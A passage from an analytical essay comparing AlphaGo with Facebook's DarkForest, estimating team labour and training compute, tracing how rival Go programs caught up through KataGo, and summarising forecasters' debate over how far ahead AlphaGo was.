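The first row is the least certain because it is what remains after subtracting the other two. It would be about 730 if darkfmcts3 was one rank weaker than Crazy Stone and Zen. Judging by the handicap games, the value network's row may be too high.

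### Could AlphaGo have beaten Fan Hui without a value network?

On DeepMind's scale, Fan Hui was rated 2908 and single-machine AlphaGo without its value network was rated 2416, which implies that the program had about a 6% chance of beating Fan in a single game. DeepMind did not test a distributed version without a value network. If the extra hardware still added 250 points, that version would have had about a 20% chance of winning each game against Fan and about a 6% chance of winning at least three games out of five.

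The estimate is very different if the value network was worth only 190 points, as in the handicap games against Crazy Stone and Zen. Distributed AlphaGo would then have been rated about 2950 without it, slightly above Fan, with about a 56% chance of winning each game and a 61% chance of winning the match. Even these figures may be too precise, since only ten games connect Fan's rating to AlphaGo's.

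## How much of the lead came from people, time and training compute?

DeepMind put perhaps nine times as much labour into AlphaGo as Facebook put into DarkForest, and at least eight times as many GPU-days into training. The extra labour explains AlphaGo's lead better than the extra training does. Most of the extra training went into a policy network that was no better than DarkForest's, and Facebook probably had enough GPUs to train a value network. But nobody on Facebook's project had built a Go program before, and the team had much less time to work out how to train a value network.

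### One researcher and a team of twelve

Tian compared the two projects in his May 2016 article. He described DarkForest as exploratory research that one person started without experience in the field. The project had run for eight or nine months, with only three or four of concentrated work. AlphaGo was a star project for a large DeepMind team. At least four or five of the twenty authors on its paper had spent years on computer Go, and the team was 18 months old.

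Synced's *Ready, Set, Go! Meet Yuandong Tian* (2017) gives more detail on Facebook's side. Tian came from Google's self-driving car team, specialised in computer vision and had hardly played Go. In May 2015 he suggested the project to Zhu, his intern and an amateur Go player. Their first network reached about 1 to 2 kyu. Zhu's internship ended in August, and Tian refined the network for two weeks before putting it on the KGS Go server. An engineer later helped him spread the search over many GPUs.

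AlphaGo started nearly as small. According to the American Go E-Journal, Huang told the 2016 US Go Congress that it began in 2014 as a project for two people, Silver and himself. Maddison, an intern, developed the policy network, and the program improved significantly in the second half of that year after the team added it. In the University of Toronto's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, Maddison describes the project growing to an industrial scale. Hurley (2025), in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, reports that the core team had about 12 people at its largest, including specialists who made the networks run efficiently on the hardware. The AlphaGo paper also lists managers and advisers among its authors.

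These accounts allow a rough estimate of the labour. If Silver, Huang and Maddison worked on AlphaGo throughout 2014, and the team then grew steadily from 3 people to 12 by October 2015, AlphaGo took 36 person-months in the first year and about 68 in the next nine months, or roughly 100 in all. DarkForest took about 12 at most, nine for Tian and three for Zhu, not counting the engineers. That is a ratio of about eight to one, but the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large, since neither company has published staffing records.

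DeepMind's head start is also uncertain. Tian's 18 months run to spring 2016, which puts the start of work on AlphaGo in autumn 2014. Silver recalled about two years' work before the match against Lee Sedol, which puts it in early 2014, and according to Hurley, Google dates it to 2013. When AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, the team had worked for about 12 months by Tian's dating and about 19 by Silver's, while Facebook's project was five months old. The earlier start explains only part of the gap in October, because DarkForest at ten months old was still far weaker than the October AlphaGo.

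### Experience with Go programs

David Silver had worked on computer Go since about 2003. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalls leaving the games industry to write a doctoral thesis on learning Go through self-play, when children could give the best programs large handicaps and still win. At the University of Alberta, he also worked with Sylvain Gelly on MoGo, the first program to reach master level on the small 9-by-9 board.

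In 2011, Aja Huang completed a doctoral thesis on Monte Carlo tree search in Go, with Coulom as a supervisor. His program Erica won the gold medal at the 2010 Computer Olympiad, and he then worked on Erica and Fuego as a researcher in Alberta, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Shih-Chieh Huang*. The Taiwanese magazine 數理人文 reports that DeepMind began recruiting experts in machine learning and computer Go, including Silver and Huang, about three years before the match against Lee.

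AlphaGo's developers Silver and Huang had already published papers on several problems that later affected DarkForest, and the AlphaGo paper cites them. In 2010 Huang and Coulom studied how a Go program should divide its thinking time, and AlphaGo drew on their work to spend most of its time in the middle of the game. DarkForest lost a game it was winning against Zen in January 2016 because of a bug in its time management. Silver in 2009 and Huang in 2011 worked on *simulation balancing*, which trains a rollout policy to give the right average result instead of the most accurate individual moves. AlphaGo's rollout policy learned from human moves instead, but its developers already knew that move accuracy is a poor measure of a rollout policy, which Tian concluded only after trying to copy AlphaGo's. Huang's 2013 paper on the limits of MCTS in Go is cited in the AlphaGo paper as evidence that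 rollouts often misjudge positions.

The AlphaGo paper credits eight people with designing the search, twelve with designing and training the networks, and four with building the system for testing new versions. Only Silver and Huang are in all three groups, so they could apply this experience in all three areas.

But experience alone was not enough. The programmers of Zen and Crazy Stone had spent far longer on Go than Tian, yet DarkForest came within a rank of their programs in less than a year. What specialists knew could also discourage them. According to lecture slides from the University of Alberta (2017), computer Go researchers before AlphaGo considered hand-written and learned knowledge good for choosing moves but hopeless for judging positions. DeepMind's advantage was that Silver and Huang knew the old methods well and worked with deep learning specialists.

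### What each company wanted

In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says DeepMind's project began with the question of whether deep learning could predict the winner or find a good move from a Go position. He thought that if a network could reach amateur dan level without search, it would be time to "hit the accelerate button".

Silver recounts on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team made a bet on whether this was possible. A new colleague who was a dan-level player played the network and lost. Silver then felt that a program would inevitably reach world-champion level, and he wanted DeepMind to build it. He and Hassabis decided to bring in more people, with the goal of beating the world's best players.

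Facebook's network passed the same milestone in the autumn of 2015, when darkforest and its successors reached dan ranks on KGS. The company was interested in the work, and Zuckerberg wrote that Tian sat about 20 feet from his desk, but Tian did most of the work himself. He also had a different aim, to explore what a policy network could do and let the public try it. Tian says he put the bot on KGS in a spirit of openness, while DeepMind worked mostly in secret. Both companies had similar early evidence that neural networks could play Go, but only DeepMind is known to have responded by building a large team.

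### How much training compute each program used

Both papers report how long training took, so the programs' training compute can be compared in GPU-days. A GPU-day is the work one GPU does in one day.

| Network | GPUs | Time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo: human-trained policy network | 50 | 3 weeks | 1,050 |
| AlphaGo: self-play policy network | 50 | 1 day | 50 |
| AlphaGo: value network | 50 | 1 week | 350 |
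| **AlphaGo: total** | | | **1,450** |
| DarkForest: one network, 50–60 epochs | 4 | about 2 weeks | 56 |
| DarkForest: one network, 200 epochs | 4 | 6–7 weeks | 167–200 |

AlphaGo used about 26 times as much training compute as DarkForest, on the shorter estimate of DarkForest's training time. An epoch for DarkForest was 10,000 training steps and took five to six hours. Tian and Zhu write that a network performed well after 50 to 60 epochs, but that their best accuracy took "hundreds of epochs". If that means 200, the ratio falls to about 8. These figures leave out failed experiments and repeated runs. DeepMind went through its training sequence twice, and Facebook trained several networks.

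A GPU-day may also represent different amounts of work in the two projects. Facebook used Nvidia K40m cards, while DeepMind did not name its GPU model. Counting the positions that each policy network processed in training avoids this problem. AlphaGo's human-trained network processed 340 million batches of 16 positions, or about 5.4 billion positions. A DarkForest network processed about 140 million in 55 epochs, or 39 times fewer. But each position took about four times as much arithmetic in DarkForest, because its layers had twice as many filters and each filter combines the outputs of all the filters in the layer below. By this measure, DeepMind used about 10 times as much computation as Facebook to train its policy network, or less than 3 times as much if DarkForest trained for 200 epochs. In GPU-days, the ratios are 19 and about 6.

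The table also omits the compute used to play the 30 million games that supplied the value network's training positions. Silver and colleagues give no figure for this, but it can be estimated from the training of the self-play network, in which 50 GPUs played 1.28 million games and updated the network's weights in one day. At that rate, 30 million games would take about 1,170 GPU-days. Playing games without learning from them takes less compute. If a game lasts 200 moves and the network takes 4.8 milliseconds per move, the total is about 330 GPU-days, and it would be lower if each GPU processed many positions at once. With either estimate included, AlphaGo's total is between about 1,800 and 2,600 GPU-days, which is 10 to 47 times the figure for a DarkForest network.

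### What more effort could have bought Facebook

More training of DarkForest's policy network would have helped little. DeepMind used 1,050 GPU-days to train AlphaGo's, which predicted human moves slightly less accurately than DarkForest's. A value network would have been a better use of extra effort, but it was harder to train.

Tian calls the value network the hardest part of AlphaGo to train, for two reasons. Its only output is the chance of winning, so it learns from each example only whether the game was won or lost. This is a very weak training signal compared with a human move, which picks out one of up to 361 points. The network also overfits easily. At Facebook, a value network trained from scratch hardly learned at all. Training worked only when Tian copied the weights of the first few layers from a policy network, which had already learned to detect useful patterns of stones.

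Tian published this in May 2016, so the trials may have come after DeepMind's paper. Silver and colleagues do not mention copying weights this way. They may have left the detail out, or their 30 million separate games may have made it unnecessary. Either way, a team that tried the obvious method first would have seen it fail and needed time to find out why.

Tian and Zhu had tried a related idea, training a network to predict both moves and who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. They found that it learned faster with the extra task. Ownership gives the network a target for every point, which is much more information than the result alone, and adding up the predictions gives an estimate of the score. This could have led to another kind of value network, but they do not report using the predictions to judge positions in a search.

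Facebook probably had enough hardware to train a value network like AlphaGo's. Training AlphaGo's value network and generating its training games took roughly 700 to 1,500 GPU-days. The 44 GPUs that darkfmcts3 used on KGS could have done that work in about two to five weeks, if they were as fast as DeepMind's and Tian could have kept them for that long. A team that already knew the method could have managed this, but discovering the method would have taken several such runs, as well as people to work on the value network while others improved the search.

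A larger team could also have tested DarkForest more thoroughly. According to Hurley, DeepMind's researchers would sketch an idea on a whiteboard, run the code and follow the scores on an internal leaderboard. A second experienced programmer might have found the bugs in DarkForest's first search and the bug in its time management earlier.

### How the participants explain the gap

Tian concludes that AlphaGo took systematic work and that a breakthrough on one or two points could not have produced it. He gives the most credit to the experience that Silver and Huang built up during their doctorates and in more than five years afterwards. As DarkForest's developer, he had a reason to prefer this explanation, since having had fewer people is less embarrassing than having missed an important idea. But he also writes that the two men deserved their honours and that the value network's success surprised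 him. The ablations partly support his conclusion, because AlphaGo was still much stronger than DarkForest without its value network.

DeepMind's accounts give more credit to the methods. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) reports a lecture in which Huang made that point to computer-games researchers, though he also said he had learned a lot from their community. In his tenth-anniversary article of March 2026, Hassabis attributes AlphaGo's success to deep neural networks combined with search and reinforcement learning, and does not mention the size of the team or the computing power it used. He presents the match as proof that the technology was ready for DeepMind's real goal of speeding up science. This gives him a reason to emphasise general methods rather than years of experience with Go programs, which would not carry over to other problems.

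Silver's recollections are closer to Tian's view. He says the project started small, succeeded early, and then received more people and a clear goal, so the decision to expand it is part of the explanation for AlphaGo's lead. His memory of the early research is less reliable on one point. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team's first paper showed a network could predict the winner, but the 2014 paper covered only the choice of moves.

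Tian told Synced (2017) that the paper on AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games, was much better than the January 2016 paper because its method was clean and standardised. This also fits his explanation of the 2016 program, which had more separate parts, so its strength depended more on people who could make them work together.

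## How quickly did other teams catch up once AlphaGo was published?

Ten months after DeepMind published AlphaGo, the Japanese program DeepZenGo beat a leading professional in a game without handicap stones. AlphaGo had first done this in secret, more than 13 months before DeepZenGo. DeepMind had meanwhile improved its program, so rivals were matching old versions of AlphaGo while the newest one stayed well ahead. Teams caught up faster with AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games. Facebook had its own version about six months after AlphaGo Zero was published, and in 2019 a program trained on fewer than 30 GPUs overtook Facebook's.

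We can count these delays from DeepMind's internal result, to measure how far ahead its team was, or from publication, to measure how long a capable rival needed to catch up once it could read how the program worked.

### Policy networks had already spread by March 2016

By Tian's count, six of the eight finalists at the UEC Cup in March 2016, including Zen and Crazy Stone, used deep convolutional networks. The tournament began 52 days after DeepMind's paper appeared. A policy network takes weeks to train, and joining it to a search takes longer, so most of these teams had probably started before the paper came out.

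Tian attributes the change partly to DarkForest's success on KGS. He developed DarkForest, so he had a reason to favor that explanation, and other teams could also have started from the two papers of December 2014 or from the network that Schmicker released in April 2015. Coulom confirmed to Tian that his program Crazy Stone, like AlphaGo, expanded a position only after the search had visited it a number of times.

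Takeshi Ito and Masakazu Muramatsu, who work at the university that hosts the UEC Cup, wrote in *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (伊藤 and 村松, April 2016) that the papers of 2014 and 2015 had foreshadowed AlphaGo's ability to predict moves. Go programmers were surprised instead by a network that could evaluate positions.

Adding a policy network was not enough to bring the older programs to professional level. Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi in March, but with three handicap stones. In June, the professional Hajin Lee beat Crazy Stone in an even game.

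### The first rivals at professional strength

Zen improved quickly during 2016. These are some of its games against professionals, as listed by computer-go.info:

| Date in 2016 | Opponent | Zen's handicap stones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Atsushi Ida, 8p | 4 | Zen won |
| 23 March | Koichi Kobayashi, 9p | 3 | Zen won |
| 7 June | Yoko Takemiya, 6p | 2 | Zen won |
| 25 July | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 2 | Zen lost |
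| 25 July | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 3 | Zen won |
| 27 July | Cho Hye-Yeon, 9p | 2 | Zen won |
| 23 August | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 2 | Zen lost |
| 19–23 November | Cho Chikun, 9p | none | Zen won one game of three |

In September, Zen reached 9d, the highest rank on the KGS server, according to the Nihon Ki-in's *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016). The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's professional Go association, organised the November match with a sponsor and Zen's programmer, Yoji Ojima. By then, the program was called DeepZenGo. Ojima had worked on Zen for years, and Matsuo Lab, a deep learning group at the University of Tokyo, helped develop the new version. Like AlphaGo's team, the project combined long experience of Go programs with expertise in neural networks.

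Cho was widely considered the best player in the world in the 1980s and still played at a high professional level. Each side had two hours per game. DeepZenGo lost the first game in the endgame, won the second on 20 November when one of Cho's groups died, and lost the third. It ran on 44 processor cores and four GPUs, far fewer than AlphaGo had used against Fan Hui. DeepZenGo's GPUs were newer, but the result suggests that a team could reach professional strength without the hardware AlphaGo played on.

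Michael Redmond, a 9p who commented on the match, thought Zen played at a professional level and was approaching the AlphaGo of March 2016 (*Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen 2-1; Michael Redmond’s Commentary*, American Go E-Journal, 2016). Zen judged open areas of the board well but made local mistakes, which he considered typical of neural networks. He also recognised patterns that Zen had played for years, so he did not think it had become a copy of AlphaGo.

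#### When did a rival have a value network?

The first value network in a rival Go program is hard to date. In the game on 23 August, Zen ran without one, on a server with no GPU. A version with a value network may already have existed, but been left out of this game because the server was too slow to run it. DeepZenGo probably had one by November, when it ran on four GPUs and was much stronger, but its games that month do not prove it.

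Facebook had tried to train a value network by May 2016, at most four months after the AlphaGo paper came out, so rivals could copy the idea within months. Turning the idea into a strong program probably took most of the year.

#### Fine Art, Leela and CGI

The Chinese company Tencent reportedly began work on its program, Fine Art, in early 2016 and reached professional strength by the end of the year. In March 2017, Fine Art won the UEC Cup, with DeepZenGo second. Both programs then beat Ichiriki Ryo, a Japanese 7p, in even games, 14 months after DeepMind's publication. Tencent had far more resources than most Go programmers, but it overtook Zen despite starting much later than Ojima.

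DeepZenGo was not yet better than the strongest professionals. In the same month, it played one even game against each of three leading players, Mi Yuting of China, Park Jeong Hwan of Korea and Iyama Yuta of Japan, and beat only Iyama.

Smaller teams reached a similar level within months. In February 2017, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released a free version of his program Leela that used deep learning, ran on a personal computer and played close to professional strength. CGI, an academic program from Taiwan, had lost to Chou Chun-Hsun with two handicap stones in July 2016. A year later, it beat him twice in even games, and so did Zen.

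### DeepMind had moved on by each of these dates

When DeepZenGo and Fine Art reached the level of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, DeepMind had much stronger versions:

| Date | Other teams | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Zen beats a 9p with three handicap stones | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 without a handicap |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | DeepZenGo wins one of three even games against Cho | Master, a new version of AlphaGo, wins 60 online games in a row against professionals |
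| March to May 2017 | Fine Art and DeepZenGo beat Ichiriki | Master beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 |
| October 2017 | Zen and CGI have beaten a 9p in even games | AlphaGo Zero beats Master 89–11 |

Master started playing online less than four weeks after Redmond compared Zen with the March version of AlphaGo. DeepMind rated Master 4858, about 1,100 points above the version that had beaten Lee, and estimated the difference at three handicap stones. Like AlphaGo's other ratings, this one may be inflated, but three stones is a large gap even between professionals.

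If Redmond was right, Zen took about nine months to approach the version of AlphaGo that played Lee. But at the end of 2016, the newest AlphaGo was still far ahead of Zen. A team that keeps improving its program can stay just as far ahead even when rivals soon match each older version.

Rivals also had to find some of the later improvements themselves. DeepMind published its January 2016 paper before the match against Lee, and did not describe the changes it had made for that match until October 2017.

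### Two teams train networks on the results of their own searches

Two groups in London made the next advance at nearly the same time. In May 2017, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), from University College London, presented a method called Expert Iteration. This Tian is Zheng Tian, not Facebook's Yuandong Tian. In October, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used the same central idea.

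#### The shared idea

A search guided by a policy network usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Both methods use the search as a teacher:

1. The program runs a search from each of many positions.
2. It trains the network to predict the result of the search.
3. It uses the improved network to guide the next searches, which are now better, and repeats the process.

The network learns from more than the move that the search finally chose. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 simulations went through move A, 3,000 through B and 1,000 through C. The training targets are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training reduces the loss

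L = −Σ (n(a)/N) × log p(a)

Here n(a) is the number of simulations through move a, N is the total, and p(a) is the probability the network gives the move. The loss is smallest when the network gives each move a probability equal to its share of the simulations, n(a)/N.

Anthony and colleagues tested whether this detail mattered. A network trained only on the chosen moves predicted the search's choice in 53.0% of positions, and one trained on the proportions did so in 52.3%. Yet the network trained on proportions was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, training on proportions penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them.

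AlphaGo's self-play network of 2015 learned only from the results of games. In November 2015, Facebook's researchers proposed training on search results but reported no experiment.

#### Hex and Go

Anthony and colleagues tested their method on 9-by-9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Like Go, Hex has many possible moves, but its rules are simpler and its games are quick to simulate.

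They first trained a network to imitate an ordinary MCTS program. When they used this network to guide the search, the combined program won 97% of its games against the original. Doubling the original program's simulations without adding the network would have given it a win rate of only 56% against the unmodified version.

They then compared Expert Iteration with the reinforcement learning rule DeepMind had used for AlphaGo's self-play network, starting both from the same network. Expert Iteration learned faster and improved steadily in every run. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when each used 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, but a version newer and stronger than 1.0 was not available for the test.

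AlphaGo Zero applied the idea to Go on the full board. One network had two outputs, a policy and a value, and DeepMind trained both together to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value estimate v with the game result z. The second compares the network's move probabilities with the search's proportions π, as in Expert Iteration. The third penalises large weights θ to help prevent overfitting. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no rollouts. In three days and 4.9 million games, it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

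| | Expert Iteration | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 9-by-9 Hex | 19-by-19 Go |
| First teacher | Ordinary MCTS | Search with an untrained network |
| Network | 13 convolutional layers | 79 layers in the larger version |
| Value network learns from | Games played by the network without search | Games played with search |
| Rollouts during search | Yes | No |
| Training compute | About 100,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero | Not fully published |

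The difference in compute affected the design. Anthony and colleagues estimated that a value network needed more than 100,000 independent games to avoid severe overfitting, and they did not have enough compute to play that many with search. So they had the policy network play the games without search and took one position from each, as DeepMind had done for AlphaGo.

#### What each team knew

Anthony and colleagues say that they and DeepMind developed their methods independently. DeepMind submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper before Anthony's group published the first version of theirs in May 2017, but DeepMind's paper did not come out until October. Anthony's group developed its value network before it could read that paper, though it published that part of the work afterwards. The two groups worked in the same city, so informal contact is possible, but neither could have copied the other's paper.

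Like DeepMind, Anthony and colleagues built on the published AlphaGo, and the two teams took a similar next step, as two teams had done with move prediction in 2014. DeepMind's advantage this time was that it could apply the idea at a larger scale. Expert Iteration produced a strong program for a small board, while AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world.

### Facebook reproduces AlphaGo Zero

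In December 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a simplified version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. DeepMind released neither the programs nor their code, so other teams had to build their own.

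Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, in late 2017. Volunteers ran its training games on their own computers. Tencent published another open-source program, PhoenixGo.

Facebook began its version, ELF OpenGo, in early 2018 and released it on 2 May, according to *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018). Yuandong Tian, who had led DarkForest, also led this work, this time with six co-authors and 2,000 GPUs. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the program and its results.

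ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked among the top 30 in the world. The professionals had unlimited time, while the program had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU. It also won 980 games and lost 18 against the April 2018 version of Leela Zero, then the strongest open program.

| Level | DeepMind reached it | DeepMind published it | A rival reached it | Delay from DeepMind's result | Delay from publication |
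|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even-game win over a professional | 5 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | DeepZenGo, 20 November 2016 | 13.5 months | 10 months |
| Superhuman play learned without human games | By May 2017 | October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, by 2 May 2018 | At least 11 months | About 6 months |

Facebook probably caught up faster the second time because AlphaGo Zero was simpler to copy. It had no rollout policy, a part of AlphaGo that Tian had failed to reproduce in 2016, and it used one network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. Facebook also put more people and much more hardware into the second attempt than into DarkForest. These changes came together, so this case doesn't show how much each one helped.

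DeepMind's published method did not specify several settings, including how strongly the search should favour unexplored moves and how large the imaginary losses that keep search threads apart should be, so Facebook had to choose them itself. Facebook also changed the code while training the version that played the professionals, so that exact version could not be reproduced. The final version, trained in a cleaner run, was about 150 Elo points stronger.

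ELF OpenGo matched the smaller AlphaGo Zero network at best. Tian and colleagues call its strength "arguably comparable" to that of DeepMind's networks of the same size, but they could not test this in games. ELF OpenGo was also slow to learn ladders, a tactic that DarkForest's network had misjudged, and never fully mastered them.

### KataGo reduces the cost

Facebook had trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. In 2019, David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street surpassed it with his open-source program KataGo, which took 19 days on about 27 GPUs, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports.

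| Program | Processors | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2017) | 5,000 TPUs to play the training games | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo (2018–2019) | 2,000 GPUs to play the training games | About 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo (2019) | About 27 GPUs | About 1.4 GPU-years |

TPUs are Google's own chips, so AlphaZero's figure is not directly comparable with the other two. ELF OpenGo and KataGo both used Nvidia V100 GPUs, so the estimated saving of about 50-fold is more reliable. In three 400-game matches on equal terms, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games against ELF OpenGo. Wu also estimates that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, although bugs had slowed the start of Leela Zero's training.

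Training KataGo took 1.4 GPU-years, or about 510 GPU-days, less than the estimated 1,800 to 2,600 GPU-days for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. KataGo used newer, much faster GPUs, but it was also a far stronger program.

#### Where the savings came from

Wu removed one group of techniques at a time in shorter training runs, and estimated how much more training the program then needed to reach the same strength:

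| Technique removed | Training needed, compared with full KataGo |
|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | 1.60 times |
| Inputs and small optimisations specific to Go | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches in training games | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
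| Forcing the search to explore more moves, then correcting the training targets | 1.25 times |

KataGo took one idea from DarkForest, which was to predict the opponent's reply. Tian and Zhu had also tried predicting ownership, though Wu credits later work on CGI for similar predictions.

KataGo mixes thorough and fast searches because its value output needs results from many games, which fast play produces sooner, while its policy output needs thorough searches to learn from. It searches thoroughly on a quarter of its moves, plays the rest quickly, and trains only on the positions it searched thoroughly. In its main training run, a thorough search used up to 1,000 simulations and a fast one up to 200.

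Multiplied together, the six factors reduce computation about ninefold, well short of 50-fold. Wu thinks the short tests underestimate techniques whose benefit grew during training, and that differences in implementation explain some of the remaining gap. The Go-specific inputs include liberties and ladders, which AlphaGo Zero had left out. A program could become superhuman without this knowledge, but including it reduced the computation needed for training.

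### Where open Go programs stand in 2026

KataGo was the strongest public Go program in 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). By then, its latest networks had received more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much as the run that passed ELF OpenGo. The same paper showed that a program trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses could beat it, so a program can be superhuman in normal games and still handle some positions badly.

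In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo. Shin won the July series two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap. He also had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

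Shin began the deciding game with a lead worth about 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He had lost the first game despite the handicap and won the second by 4.5 points. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) gives his winning margin in the third as 11.5 points.

The result suggests that, under these conditions, KataGo is about two stones stronger than the best human player, though three games are too few for a precise estimate. Shin was also one of the four professionals who played ELF OpenGo in 2018, and he lost all five of his games.

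### Which ingredients other teams had, and when

Other teams already had some of AlphaGo's parts in January 2016 and took much longer to add others. The delays below are measured from DeepMind's publication on 27 January 2016. Several are upper limits, because commercial teams seldom published the date they added a part.

| Ingredient | Who had it before January 2016 | Who had it afterwards, and how soon |
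|---|---|---|
| Deep policy network | DeepMind, Clark and Storkey, Facebook, Schmicker | Zen, Crazy Stone and most other UEC finalists within 2 months |
| Search on many processors | DeepMind, Facebook, and older programs such as Zen and MoGo | Already common |
| Expanding a position only after several visits | DeepMind, possibly Crazy Stone | Crazy Stone within 4 months |
| Search priors from a deep network | DeepMind | Expert Iteration, in Hex, within 16 months |
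| Strong rollouts | DeepMind, and Zen and Crazy Stone with hand-written rules | Facebook partly within 2 months; AlphaGo Zero no longer needed them after 21 months |
| Value network | DeepMind; Facebook had only proposed one | Facebook in trials within 4 months; DeepZenGo probably within 10 months |
| Training a network on its own searches | No working Go program known; Facebook had proposed it | Expert Iteration, in Hex, within 16 months; AlphaGo Zero within 21 months; ELF OpenGo within 27 months |
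| Superhuman play | No one | DeepMind within 2 months, against Lee Sedol; ELF OpenGo within 27 months |

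## What do forecasters infer from AlphaGo's lead?

Forecasters have drawn conflicting lessons from AlphaGo. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees it as evidence that one project with a better method can suddenly move far ahead of everyone else. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, attribute much of the lead to the resources DeepMind brought to a field where few people worked. The economist Robin Hanson thinks a program for a single game is poor evidence either way.

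DarkForest combined a policy network with search, as AlphaGo did, but was much weaker. Ideas can therefore spread quickly while one project keeps a large lead in performance, which is a problem for the simplest version of each of these arguments.

The dispute extends beyond Go to whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it outstripped the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this possibility, which they called "foom", in 2008. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hanson defines in *How Different AGI Software* as software with near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy. A team that built such a system well before anyone else might gain enormous power.

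### How far ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

In *Modeling progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) complained that people seldom state claims about the pace of AI precisely enough to test, and suggested ways to account for hardware, algorithms and human work. For AlphaGo, that means asking what earlier Go programmers could have done with the same hardware, training data and staff. Writing in early 2016, before the match against Lee Sedol, Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years early compared with the published record, but saw no clear break from a trend adjusted for those inputs.

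He also doubted that the result was as unexpected as the press suggested. Coulom had thought such a victory was about a decade away. But in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman programs in four years, about a year too early. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who had helped solve a form of poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most.

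Brundage cited DarkForest as a sign that Go programs were already improving quickly. Darkfmcts3 had reached 5d on KGS, two or three ranks above where Facebook's program had been a few months earlier. But Zen and Crazy Stone had already reached 6d, so DarkForest is evidence of how fast a newcomer could approach the best programs rather than how fast those programs were improving. His better example is Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7d in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks. One extra rank would reduce single-machine AlphaGo's lead over Zen from about 1,000 points to about 770.

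Hardware explains less of AlphaGo's lead than Brundage suggested. He pointed out that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional level. More than half of that gain came from adding a second GPU to a single machine, which many teams could have afforded. Single-machine AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was also about four-fifths as large as the distributed version's, and DarkForest used more GPUs than that machine had. Training data doesn't explain the gap with DarkForest either, because both teams trained on games from KGS.

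Brundage's point about effort is better supported, since DeepMind put roughly eight or nine times as much labour into AlphaGo as Facebook put into DarkForest. He proposed separating the causes by comparing darkfmcts3 and AlphaGo on equal hardware, or by running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. Neither DeepMind nor Facebook published such a comparison.

The historical record also mixes the effects of better programs and bigger computers. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots programs' results in games against people over many years, but the hardware ranged from two-core laptops, at an event in November 2014, to the 1,202 CPUs that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui.

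#### The answer depends on the starting point

In written exchanges with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano estimated that Go programs had gained about 200 Elo points a year, or a little less than one amateur rank. He estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five ranks stronger than the best programs of 2012, roughly in line with that trend, and attributed one of those ranks to extra hardware.

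AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead, at about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years' worth of progress in five years. Christiano at first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of schedule, but raised his best guess to about ten after considering its hardware and the tendency of self-play ratings to exaggerate.

His method gives a different answer for the Fan Hui version if the comparison starts with Crazy Stone as DeepMind tested it:

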